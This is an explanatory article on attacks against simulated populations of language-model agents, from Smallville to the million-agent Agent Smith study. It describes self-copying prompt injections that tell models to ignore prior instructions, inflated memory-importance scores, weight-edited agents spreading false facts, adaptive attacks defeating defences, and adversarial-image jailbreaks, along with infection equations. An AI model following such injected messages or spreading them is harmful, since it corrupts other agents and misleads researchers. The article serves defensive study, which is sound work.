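# Security of simulated populations of language-model agents

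## What a simulated population is and how it can be attacked

A simulated population is a set of language-model agents that interact under fixed rules while researchers study the group's behaviour. Each agent has a role and a memory. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. An agent is a language model plus the software that describes a situation to it and carries out its reply. Populations range from about ten agents to a million, and researchers use them to study societies, markets and networks of AI systems. An attacker can target the behaviour of a single agent or the behaviour of the group.

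Researchers were simulating societies from the bottom up long before language models existed. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) traces the method from hand-written rules, through equations (one model moves pedestrians by a pull from their destination and a push from neighbours and obstacles), to machine learning. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) points out that, until recently, modellers had to specify every social tendency in advance, including when an agent cooperates, whom it talks to and what it remembers. A language model learns such tendencies from its training text, but this flexibility makes the simulation less secure. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) notes that an outside disturbance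 could push a rule-based agent only as far as its author's rules allowed. A language-model agent has no such limit, and anyone who can get text into its input can try to steer it.

### A town of 25 agents

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues built the best-known simulated population, the 25 residents of Smallville, a game-like town with a café, a bar, a park and a school. One model, the then-current version of ChatGPT, generated the behaviour of all 25. Verbs such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand here, as Park and colleagues caution.

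The researchers distinguished the residents by writing a paragraph about each one, giving an occupation, a family and some opinions of the neighbours. John Lin, for instance, runs the pharmacy, lives with his wife and son, and thinks well of the old man next door. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as one of the resident's first memories.

The environment is a tree of places and objects, each with a status, such as a stove that is on or off. At every time step, the model writes a sentence about what a resident is doing, and the game engine turns it into movement or a change to an object. Residents notice others in the same area, and the software then determines whether they walk past or start a conversation. Other simulations instead use a network that fixes in advance who can interact with whom. The pattern of connections is the network topology, and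 an agent with many connections is a hub.

Memory needs the most supporting software, because a resident soon accumulates more experience than a model can read at once. The software records every observation in a list that Park and colleagues call the memory stream, along with the times it was created and last retrieved. When a resident has to act, the software scores every entry on three criteria.

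- **Recency** falls by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the software last retrieved the entry. After a day the value is about 0.89, after a week about 0.43.
- **Importance** is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the entry first goes in. Tidying a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date an 8.
- **Relevance** measures how close the entry is in meaning to the present situation. The software turns both texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) and takes the cosine of the angle between them.

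It then rescales each count to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up:

$$score = \alpha_{recency} \cdot recency + \alpha_{importance} \cdot importance + \alpha_{relevance} \cdot relevance$$

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Suppose a neighbour walks in and the agent's memories are scored and rescaled. This morning's breakfast scores 1 for recency and 0 for the other two, while last week's quarrel with that neighbour scores 0.1 for recency and 0.9 and 0.8 for the other two. The quarrel ranks higher, with a total of 1.8 against 1 for breakfast. The highest-scoring entries that fit go into the model's prompt, and the model uses them to write the next action.

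The software also makes the resident reflect two or three times a day, when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150. It shows the model the latest 100 entries in the memory stream and asks for the three most salient questions those entries could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and has the model draw conclusions from them. The software saves these conclusions, along with the resident's plans for the day, as new entries in the memory stream.

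Three features of this design help an attacker. The model scores an entry's importance from its wording, so anyone who controls the wording influences the score. Each retrieval resets a memory's recency, so a memory that is retrieved often always counts as recent. A reflection based on a false entry is stored as a separate record, so deleting the false entry does not remove the reflection.

The town also shows how far a single sentence can spread without any attack. Park and colleagues gave one resident, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days she invited people, others passed the news on, one resident asked another to come as her date, and five agents came to the café at the right time. The researchers had scripted only Isabella's intention and one resident's crush on another. An attacker's sentence can spread the same way, so one agent's message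 can infect a whole town.

### Environment, agents and rules

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, give a formal description that fits Smallville and most of its successors. A simulation is a triple

$$\mathcal{H} = (\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}, \mathcal{R})$$

in which $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment, $\mathcal{F} = \{f_1, \dots, f_n\}$ the agents and $\mathcal{R}$ the rules. The environment has two components, a set $\mathcal{S}$ of possible states and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of evaluation procedures. Each agent is a function that takes a message $m$ and the current state $s$ and returns an action $a$:

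$$f_i : (m, s) \mapsto a$$

The rules determine who interacts with whom and how actions change the state. Memory has no symbol of its own, so it is simplest to count it as part of $s$. The procedures in $\mathcal{V}$ produce the collective outcome, which is the population-level quantity that the simulation reports, such as a shared convention, an average opinion, or the money lost to fraud. In the party example, it would be the number of guests.

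An attacker can target anything these symbols stand for. Most published attacks start from $m$, the text an agent reads, because a language model receives instructions and other text in one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, the attacker exploits this by placing text in something the agent will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. A notice on the café wall telling residents to announce that the party is off would be an injection if residents obeyed it. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules and induces harmful output. One message can be both an injection and a jailbreak. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reserves the term "prompt infection" for an injection that reaches an agent from inside the system, such as from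 another agent. Taillandier and colleagues think agents with detailed personas are especially vulnerable, because misleading cues in a conversation become part of the context from which the agent later reasons.

### One agent or the whole group

An attack on an individual first succeeds when one agent takes the action the attacker chose. That agent is then compromised, meaning that an attacker has changed or controls its instructions, memory, inputs or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). An attack on group dynamics succeeds when the collective outcome shifts by more than it varies between clean runs (runs without an attack). The comparison with clean runs is essential because, as *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* describes, small local differences can compound into very different group outcomes even when nobody interferes. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026)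 adds that open-ended simulations leave more design choices about communication and memory open, so such differences can start in more places.

Either attack can succeed without the other. For example, twenty residents talk for a simulated day and then vote on whether to hold a party at the café or in the park. In ten clean runs, the café gets between 11 and 15 votes. In another run, an attacker inserts a sentence into one resident's memory, and that resident votes for the park but does not try to persuade anyone else. The attacker gets the action they wanted from that agent, but the café still gets 12 votes, which is within the range of the clean runs.

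In another run the attacker leaves every resident's memory and instructions alone. Three newcomers without a vote enter the town and do nothing but mention, truthfully, each pleasant thing about the park. The residents weigh what they hear just as their designers intended, and the café gets 4 votes. (Merely hearing a newcomer does not make a resident compromised; otherwise the word would cover everyone the attacker ever spoke to.)

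The vote is an invented example, but the mechanism has experimental support. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and cite experiments in which individually true reports led a group to a false conclusion. They also insist that a change in behaviour is a security failure only if it violates a property that someone has stated and means to protect. Three newcomers praising a park are campaigning, which many towns allow, but they become attackers once the study has undertaken to report what the residents would have preferred without them.

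Not every failure in a population is a failure of the group. Yang and colleagues distinguish between attacks that work just as well on an agent by itself, attacks that interaction makes worse, and effects that appear only when agents combine or that have no meaning for a single agent, such as collusion. Where the comparison makes sense, repeating the attack without the interaction shows whether the failure depends on the group.

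### Describing an attacker

A security result means little unless the reader knows the attacker's access, knowledge, and goal, and how many agents the attacker controlled.

Attackers differ most in their access to the simulation. In Smallville, Park and colleagues gave users several controls that were meant for friendly use but that a hostile user could exploit. A user could address a resident as its "inner voice", which made the resident more likely to treat the words as a directive. When a user told John in this way that he was going to run for office, John decided to run and told his family. A user could also rewrite the status of an object, such as setting a stove to "burning", and the resident would react to the fire. Finally, a user could enter as a new resident, and the others treated the newcomer as they treated each other.

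| Access | What it would mean in the town | Part of the formal description |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Rewriting a notice or an object that residents perceive | $m$ or $s$ |
| Memory | Adding a false event to a resident's memory stream | $s$ |
| Instructions | Speaking as the inner voice, or editing the standing prompt | $f_i$ |
| Weights | Retraining the model behind one resident, or behind all | $f_i$ |
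| An ordinary account | Moving in as a resident and talking | a new member of $\mathcal{F}$ |

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by position instead: outside the system, at its user interface, among its members, or in shared infrastructure such as the message router. The last position gives an attacker access to $\mathcal{R}$. An attacker who controls the router can change which messages each agent receives without modifying any agent.

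*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) is a good example of how to specify what an attacker knows. Its attacker can insert content into agents' inputs, corrupt entries in a shared knowledge base and publish malicious plug-ins, but knows nothing about the model that screens for attacks and does not adapt to it. The paper explicitly leaves adaptive attackers out of scope, so a defence that holds under these assumptions has not been tested against an attacker who rewrites a message until it gets past the screening model.

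If one person adds five false residents to a town of 25, those five make up a sixth of the enlarged population. This is a Sybil attack, in which a single attacker poses as several independent participants. Experiments on committed minorities, agents that always promote one option, measure how large a share of the population they must be to overturn a convention. But Yang and colleagues object that a claim that a population is safe up to some fraction of malicious agents is incomplete unless it specifies who may join and who counts as a member. Even without a Sybil attack, 25 residents that run on the same model weights may err in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent participants.

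*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim to push the output towards a value the attacker chooses, from untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer. The difference matters for a group because moving a town from one convention to a specific other one is a different task from preventing it from settling on any.

### How published taxonomies sort the threats

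Several groups have published lists of threats to systems of many agents, and they classify the threats differently. Some sort them by the part under attack. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish attacks on perception, reasoning, memory, action, multi-agent dynamics and the human supervisor. Only the attacks on multi-agent dynamics concern the group. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts threats into layers. At the layer where agents coordinate, it locates the failure in the graph of interactions, so hardening each agent separately cannot be enough.

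Others classify attacks by consequence. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) lists malicious collusion, viral infection and systemic collapse, while *LLM agents security duality* (2026) includes collective cognitive bias. Yang and colleagues use seven categories, of which three bear most directly on simulated populations: influence that spreads beyond the agent where it entered, loss of independence between agents that should provide separate evidence, and corrupted group decisions. Leaked secrets and misused authority, two of the other categories, matter less in a simulation whose agents hold no passwords. Yang and colleagues found far more direct work on spread and group manipulation than on attacks that slowly redirect a system's goals.

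The most widely read lists come from people concerned with deployed agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a ranking by OWASP, a long-standing software-security organisation. It includes poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents, and links most of its entries to real incidents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts from incentives. Agents with a common goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The paper lists security as one of seven factors that can cause such failures, with examples such as swarm attacks, social engineering at scale and cascading failures.

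Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, lists eleven threats and describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues that shows why such lists are needed. The experimenters split the job of writing vulnerable code between Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker jailbroken model. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Both would have passed if tested separately, and *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) observes that most security research still studies models individually. One of the eleven threats requires no attacker, because harmful behaviour can emerge from the interaction between agents, which is another reason to measure runs without an attacker first.

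### Whom a successful attack harms

When a simulated population is used for research, the damage from an attack is a false finding. Suppose a health agency tests two vaccination messages on a simulated town, and a few planted posts make the worse one look better. The real people who later receive that message are harmed. This example is hypothetical, but *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* reports that simulations increasingly inform decisions in policy and public health. False findings are also hard to spot afterwards. Taillandier and colleagues argue that when an agent makes an unexpected choice after a conversation, researchers cannot reliably tell genuine emergent behaviour from drift set off by a phrase in its prompt history. Wang and colleagues hold that current simulations do not reproduce human behaviour reliably even when nobody tampers with them.

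When the population stands in for agents that a company plans to release, the danger is false assurance. The company can deploy the agents because the simulated attack failed, and its customers can then face an attack that the simulation left out. Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. They recommend more simulations and, separately, studies of how well those simulations match real deployments. The match is poor in at least one respect. An attacker can join an open network, but of the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 kept the membership fixed and the other two allowed only limited additions under a single administrator. Simulations can also overstate the danger, and Yang and colleagues warn against concluding from a weakness in a benchmark that the same failure is common in deployed systems.

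### Families of defence

Defences differ in what they act on, and many systems combine several.

- **Isolation** cuts or limits the connections through which an agent can affect others; *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) treats it as a basic design principle.
- **Monitoring** watches messages or behaviour for signs that an agent is compromised, sometimes through a dedicated guard agent.
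- **Immunisation** prepares agents beforehand, for example with stored examples of an attack, so that they refuse the real one.
- **Trust weighting** gives an agent's word more or less influence according to its record.
- **Robust aggregation** combines many answers so that a limited number of false ones cannot move the result far.
- **Identity control** restricts who may join and what they may do, which is the direct answer to a Sybil attack.
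- **Provenance tracking** records where each piece of stored text came from.

Of these, provenance tracking may be what a town like Smallville most lacks after an attack. Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment, and that stopping the source does not repair what has already spread. If a planted memory has gone through a few reflections and conversations before anyone isolates the agent that received it, memories derived from it are already in the memory streams of residents who never met the attacker, and someone has to find them.

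## A simulated town in which one agent's message infects the rest

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) measured how far a hostile message spreads in simulated towns whose residents have the same kind of memory as Smallville's. The towns had 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 residents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each turn, the software paired residents at random for four-exchange conversations. Residents did not share memories, so the message could reach a new resident only through conversation.

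The attacker controlled one resident at the start, which was 10% of the population in the smallest town and 2% in the largest. Lee and Tiwari overwrote that resident's standing instructions, as a hostile player of a game might, and then did not intervene again. They did not hide the message in a file because townspeople do not read documents on behalf of a user.

### How the message passes from agent to agent

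The message tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, carry out a task chosen by the attacker, and repeat the whole message, including the request to repeat it. A model that complies repeats the message in its next line of dialogue. The software adds that line to the partner's prompt, and the partner's model may then do the same.

In the town, a copy also has to last until the next conversation. Transmission can fail because the model ignores the message when reading it, or because the software doesn't retrieve it from memory when the resident meets someone new.

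Lee and Tiwari tested whether a malicious message needs to copy itself to spread through task teams, chains of agents where the first reads an email, PDF or web page and the others refine the answer. They compared a self-copying message with one that only asked the first agent to pass on an order. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the message that didn't copy itself seldom compromised more than two agents. Data theft needed at least three (one to read the document, one to fetch the data and one to send it out), so in those teams it depended on copying.

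### Time to full infection

The message reached every resident in towns of all five sizes. For the two smallest towns, Lee and Tiwari report the time this took both in turns and as a percentage of the population (4.7 turns for 10 residents is 47%). For the three larger towns they report only percentages, which convert to about 7.0, 9.7 and 10.7 turns when multiplied by the number of residents.

| Residents | Turns as a share of population | Turns to full infection | Fewest turns possible |
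|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 4.7 | 4 |
| 20 | 31.5% | 6.3 | 5 |
| 30 | 23.3% | 7.0 (derived) | 5 |
| 40 | 24.2% | 9.7 (derived) | 6 |
| 50 | 21.4% | 10.7 (derived) | 6 |

The last column follows from the pairing. If each resident has one partner per turn, the number of infected residents can at most double each turn, so after $t$ turns it is no higher than $2^t$. At that rate, four turns are enough for 10 residents ($2^4 = 16$) and six for 50 ($2^6 = 64$). The smallest town came close to this limit, so nearly every early conversation between an infected and a clean resident must have passed the message on.

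Doubling alone makes the percentages fall as towns get larger, so the fact that a town five times as large needed 2.3 times as many turns does not show that its residents were easier to infect. Lee and Tiwari nevertheless interpret the falling percentages as a sign that infection becomes more efficient in larger populations. In every town, the number of infected residents rose quickly and then levelled off, because they increasingly met others who already had the message. Epidemiologists use the same logistic curve for diseases.

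The infection rate was the only collective outcome the experiment measured. The residents held no votes and ran no market, so the result shows how far an attack can spread but not how it could change a study's findings.

### Why memory decided the result

The software scored memories as in Smallville and retrieved the top three for each conversation. GPT-4o gave the plain message an average importance of 1.94 out of 10 over 100 trials, about what it might give a routine chore. That message already carried an injection aimed at the resident. Lee and Tiwari then added a second one, a sentence addressed to any model that might be rating the text, and the average rose to 10. With the older GPT-3.5, it rose from 1.00 to 9.84.

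If the software rescales importance from the 1–10 range to 0–1, a score of 1.94 becomes about 0.10 and a score of 10 becomes 1. The message therefore gains 0.90 points in a sum whose maximum is 3, nearly as much as a memory would gain by moving from oldest in the list to newest. Each retrieval also resets the message's recency, which renews its advantage.

Without the added sentence, the infection died out after three turns. GPT-4o could still follow the message when it was in the prompt, but other memories soon took the three places there. With the same model and the same kind of message, one number in the memory software determined whether the infection reached every agent or died out.

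A designer could remove this weakness without changing the residents' language model, either by scoring each memory's importance according to its source or by limiting how often the software retrieves any one memory. Lee and Tiwari tested neither fix, and their defence experiments did not change how memories were scored.

### Defences tested on task teams

Lee and Tiwari tested defences on the task teams, not in the town. They proposed sender labelling, which puts the sending agent's name before each message so that the next agent can tell it from a user's request. They also adapted several defences that other researchers had designed for hostile documents, including marking, which inserts a special symbol into text from other agents to distinguish it from the user's text.

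| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Labelling alone | Attack success fell by only 5% |
| Marking alone | 0% of attacks succeeded at first, 76% after Lee and Tiwari adapted the attack |
| Marking and labelling | No attack succeeded |
| Labelling and an instruction never to modify the user's request | 3% succeeded |
| Labelling and a repeat of the user's request around each agent's message | 16% succeeded |

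Labelling probably did little alone because a model can follow instructions in a text even when the label shows where it came from. The combination worked much better, but that result does not carry over directly to a town. In a task team, legitimate orders come from the user, and a label helps the model tell them from everything else. In a town, almost everything a resident hears comes from another resident, so labelling the speaker as an agent does not help the model tell which messages to trust. Labels and marks would also have to be preserved when the software stores a conversation and retrieves it later.

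Testing a defence against a fixed attack can overstate its protection. Marking stopped everything until Lee and Tiwari reformatted the message to neutralise the symbol, so the first test alone would have suggested a perfect defence. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), designers generally developed and tested this type of defence against a fixed set of handwritten attacks. Lee and Tiwari also wrote their attacks by hand, and they acknowledge that automatically generated ones might get past labelling.

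Later work found the same gap in many other defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tuned attacks against 12 defences, most of which had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. More than 90% of the tuned attacks succeeded against most of the 12. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, where up to 50% of adaptive attacks got past the defences that did best against fixed ones.

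An attacker can also keep trying. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) counts an attacker as successful once a single attempt works. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A self-copying message makes this worse, because agents then repeat the version that got through.

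Checks that run outside the model have held up better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker adapted over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary program code, which protected known secrets by checking each response before delivery, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. In a town, similar code could look for long passages that many agents repeat word for word, but it would miss an idea that each agent rephrases.

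### A false fact that spreads by persuasion

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, studied an attack that uses no hostile instructions. They assumed that a trusted platform writes every agent's prompt, so the attacker can only supply one agent whose weights have been altered in advance. That agent joins a group chat with four others, where everyone sees every message and each agent speaks once in each of three rounds.

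To alter the agent, the attacker first trains its model to prefer long answers full of evidence to short ones, whether or not the evidence is real. The attacker then edits a single fact, using a method called ROME that changes the weights in one layer of the network. In one example, the edit makes the model identify the baseball player Kenny Lofton as a football player. When the platform asks the group to discuss Lofton's sport, the altered agent argues that he played football.

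Invented evidence can make an agent much more likely to repeat a false answer. Ju and colleagues gave single agents a false answer and then questioned them. On one set of 1,000 facts, Vicuna 7B, a small open model, repeated the false answer 48% of the time when it came without evidence and 87% of the time when it came with supporting evidence that the same model had made up.

In the group chats, Ju and colleagues tested three small open models on that set and a second one. After three rounds, the unaltered agents gave the false answer in 38% to 51% of cases on the first set and 22% to 43% on the second. Agents that had heard nothing gave it at most 5% of the time. When the attacker's version of the fact was insulting or otherwise harmful, the rates were only 10% to 18%. They attribute this drop to the models' safety training.

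Only the altered agent is compromised here, yet the group comes to believe something false, so this is an attack on group dynamics.

The unaltered agents also persuaded the altered one in some cases. The altered Vicuna agent gave the false answer 99% of the time by itself but only 63% of the time after the group discussion, while the altered LLaMA 3 agent's rate hardly changed. Larger groups also resisted better. With Vicuna, unaltered agents gave the false answer 46% of the time when there was one of them and 29% when there were nine. In Lee and Tiwari's towns, by contrast, the message took longer to spread through a larger population but still reached everyone.

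The false fact can persist after the chat ends. Ju and colleagues stored the conversations in a searchable archive and later questioned agents that had access to the archive but not the original discussion. On the first set of facts, these agents gave the false answer between 27% and 51% of the time, depending on the model and how many passages the software retrieved.

Screening for suspicious commands would not catch this attack because its messages contain none, and labeling the sender would not help because the label would be accurate. Ju and colleagues checked whether a general knowledge test would expose the altered agent, and the average scores changed by less than half a point. This is good evidence that the test would not expose altered Vicuna and LLaMA 3 agents. Gemma's unchanged score shows little, because it scored about 14% both before and after the alteration, while guessing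 among the four options yields 25%.

Ju and colleagues suggest guardian agents that check claims against outside sources, but they did not test them. A guardian could correct a false claim about Lofton's sport. It would be less useful in a simulated town, where many claims concern invented people and no outside source can settle them. Some disagreement may even be useful. Ju, Wang and colleagues found in *Investigating the Robustness of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Knowledge Conflicts* that moderate knowledge conflicts helped a team think, while too many sharply reduced its performance.

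### Tests on newer models

Both experiments date from 2024 and measured infection rates in models that developers have since replaced. In tests from 2026, some newer models resisted self-copying messages almost completely, while others still passed them on.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had agents meet in pairs and wiped their conversations between meetings, so a message could survive only in an agent's files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every message, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all of them. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so general ability did not predict resistance.

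As in the town, where an agent saved the message affected how well it spread. Agents that saved it in the file that the software loads into their standing instructions infected 55% of their next partners, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. A short warning about self-spreading ideas gave almost complete protection, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for messages to defeat it. But they describe their search method as basic, and a stronger attacker might do better.

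*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a harder route for infection, between personal assistants that never talk to each other and exchange only their users' files. In simulated workplaces of 30 assistants with three infected files at the start, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% of those on two other models. It relied on an outside service that restored a clean copy of the message whenever an assistant sent the service a file. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, because assistants seldom came across an infected file. The steep curve in Lee and Tiwari's towns therefore depends a good deal on the rule that residents keep meeting new partners.

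The stronger models cost more to attack. Finding a message that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial jobs, and the researchers abandoned a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the expense. They also tried screening what an assistant writes to memory, the town's weakest point. An off-the-shelf classifier caught every infected memory from their main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones, but they did not report adapting the attack to evade the classifier. Self-copying messages can also arise without a human author. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 OpenAI report that such messages emerged during adversarial training of its models, with no observed effect outside the simulated tools.

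Newer models are also susceptible to false claims. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped five honest agents with one instructed to promote a false claim. The agents could message each other, keep private memories, and search a small simulated web that they also wrote articles for. Across ten models, agents accepted the claims 0% to 9% of the time when asked directly and 34% to 96% after ten rounds in the group. Acceptance after ten rounds averaged 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5 and 50% for GPT-5.5.

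These rates are not directly comparable with those of Ju and colleagues, because the claims were about invented things. A model that finds several articles about a product it has never heard of has some reason to believe the product exists. But this does not fully explain the rates, since four Qwen models accepted even claims designed to be impossible 82% of the time on average.

When Yu and colleagues withdrew the promoting agent halfway through, acceptance in the two models they tested changed by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds. In their defence tests, acceptance was 84% with no defence, 80% when agents were reminded to think independently, and 83% when trustworthy pages were labelled as official. Correcting the specific claim worked better. Articles refuting the claim lowered acceptance to 57%, and a correction sent to every honest agent lowered acceptance to 28%.

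Such corrections require someone to notice the false claim first. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a belief is harder to remove from a population than to prevent, and that giving agents a simple prior belief can make them refuse all input from other agents. That refusal, however, would defeat the purpose of simulating how opinions spread.

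## One million image-reading agents and the conditions for stopping an infection

One number in the memory software determined whether Lee and Tiwari's message spread through a town or died out. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues derived a general condition for when such an infection dies out. They also attacked populations of up to a million agents, using an image as the harmful content. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads pictures as well as text, and had a name, a personality and an album of ten pictures.

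### Chats in random pairs

The agents talk in rounds, and every round follows the same steps.

1. The software splits the population at random into askers and answerers and pairs them off.
2. The asker's model reads its persona and its last three exchanges, then writes a sentence about which picture it would like to discuss.
3. Retrieval software picks the picture in the asker's album whose embedding is closest to that sentence.
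4. The asker's model writes a question about the picture, and the answerer's model replies.
5. The software saves the exchange for both agents. It adds the picture to the answerer's album only, and drops the oldest picture if the album is full.

Pictures therefore move only from the agent asking a question to the agent answering it, and the software copies them regardless of how the models react. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish this kind of spread, where the architecture does the copying, from the spread of ideas that agents must be persuaded to pass on.

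The attacker puts an altered image into an agent's album and then does nothing more. To prepare the image, the attacker needs the weights of the language model and of the retrieval software, and sample conversations from a similar population. The alterations are either too faint for a person to notice or confined to a thin border.

For the attack to work perfectly, the image has to meet three conditions with any pair of agents:

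- Whatever sentence the asker's model writes in step 2, the retrieval software picks this image.
- Whatever the asker has talked about before, its model responds to the image with the attacker's harmful question.
- Whatever the answerer has talked about before, its model responds to the image and that question with the attacker's harmful answer.

Only the first condition matters for spread. When Gu and colleagues restricted the alterations too tightly, some images still travelled through the whole population, but many of the agents carrying them no longer produced the attacker's exact words. An agent can therefore carry the image in its album without doing visible harm.

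### How fast the image spread

In populations of 256 agents that started with one carrier, 88% to 94% of agents had produced the exact harmful sentence at least once by round 16, and more than 99% had by round 24. Two simpler attacks, a picture with instructions written on it and a typed prompt planted in an agent's chat history, infected no agents. An attacker who jailbreaks one agent per round by hand reaches at most 32 of the 256 in 32 rounds.

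In the largest run, nearly all of about a million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues started this run with the same image in 1,024 agents' albums, about one in every thousand, rather than with the single infected agent described in the paper's summary. Even so, 32 rounds took eight graphics processors nearly a month, and the run tested only one harmful sentence.

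The only collective outcome the experiment measured was the infection rate. It is strong evidence that one image can spread this way among copies of a small 2023 model that share retrieval software. It provides little evidence about models whose weights an attacker cannot obtain.

### The infection equation

Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the image. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a carrier passes it on when it questions a clean agent, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses it in any one round.

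In a random chat, the asker is a carrier with probability $c$ and the answerer is clean with probability $1-c$. The chat therefore creates a new carrier with probability $\beta c(1-c)$. A population of $N$ agents holds $N/2$ chats per round, so the expected number of new carriers is $\frac{N}{2}\beta c(1-c)$, which is a share $\beta c(1-c)/2$ of the population. Meanwhile a share $\gamma c$ recovers. In a large population random fluctuations average out, which leaves

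$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{\beta c_t(1-c_t)}{2} - \gamma c_t$$

or, if time runs continuously,

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

The share stops changing when gains equal losses. Dividing both by $c$ gives $\beta(1-c)/2 = \gamma$, so the long-run share is

$$c^* = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

This is above zero only if $\beta > 2\gamma$. If $\beta \le 2\gamma$, losses exceed gains at every level of infection, and the infection dies out no matter how many agents carried the image at the start.

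The 2 is there because an agent asks questions in only half of the rounds. A carrier keeps the image for an average of $1/\gamma$ rounds and infects the agent it questions with probability $\beta$ each time, so in a clean population it infects an average of $\beta/2\gamma$ others. Epidemiologists call this the basic reproduction number, $R_0$, and an infection can persist only if $R_0$ is above 1.

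With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the infection grows when 10% of agents are carriers, because 3.6% of the population become carriers each round and only 1% recover. It shrinks when 90% are carriers, since the same 3.6% are infected but 9% recover. Infections and recoveries balance when 75% are carriers. If the recovery rate $\gamma$ rises to 0.4, the infection ends, but slowly, because $\beta = 2\gamma$ is exactly the threshold. Each case in the table starts with half the population carrying the image.

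| Recovery chance $\gamma$ (with $\beta = 0.8$) | $R_0$ | Carriers after 10 rounds | Carriers after 100 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 17% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 8% | under 0.001% | 0% |

A defender therefore needs some margin beyond the threshold. The infection rate can also be lower than the share of carriers. If 75% of agents carry the image and a carrier acts on it 95% of the time, the infection rate is about 71%.

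Gu and colleagues simulated 16,384 agents that followed the same probabilities, and the resulting curves matched these formulas. This confirms the mathematics, but real albums do not have a constant $\gamma$. An agent receives a picture every second round on average, so a ten-picture album drops the image after about 20 rounds and a two-picture album drops it after about four. If the image lasts four rounds, $\gamma \approx 0.25$, and the formula predicts that the infection levels off at 50% even with perfect transmission ($\beta = 1$). In the experiments, two-picture albums slowed the infection, but it still passed 90% after about 23 rounds.

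This is probably because carriers keep receiving the image and storing new copies, so recovery becomes rarer as the infection spreads. The extinction condition is less affected, since repeat deliveries are rare when there are few carriers. But by the same estimate, shrinking the album would meet that condition against a perfectly transmitted image only if each album held one picture.

### Why a larger population buys little time

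While carriers are rare, almost every answerer is clean, so the number of carriers grows by the same factor each round, $1 + \beta/2 - \gamma$. With perfect transmission and no recovery, the factor is 1.5. (In Lee and Tiwari's towns the number could double each round, because either partner could infect the other.) At 1.5 per round, a thousandfold increase takes about 17 rounds, whether the number of carriers starts at one or at a million. The time to infect a population therefore grows with the logarithm of its size.

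Gu and colleagues give the number of rounds $T$ needed to get from one carrier to a target share $c_T$:

$$T = \frac{2}{\beta - 2\gamma}\left[\ln N + \ln\frac{c_T(\beta - 2\gamma)}{\beta - 2\gamma - c_T\beta}\right]$$

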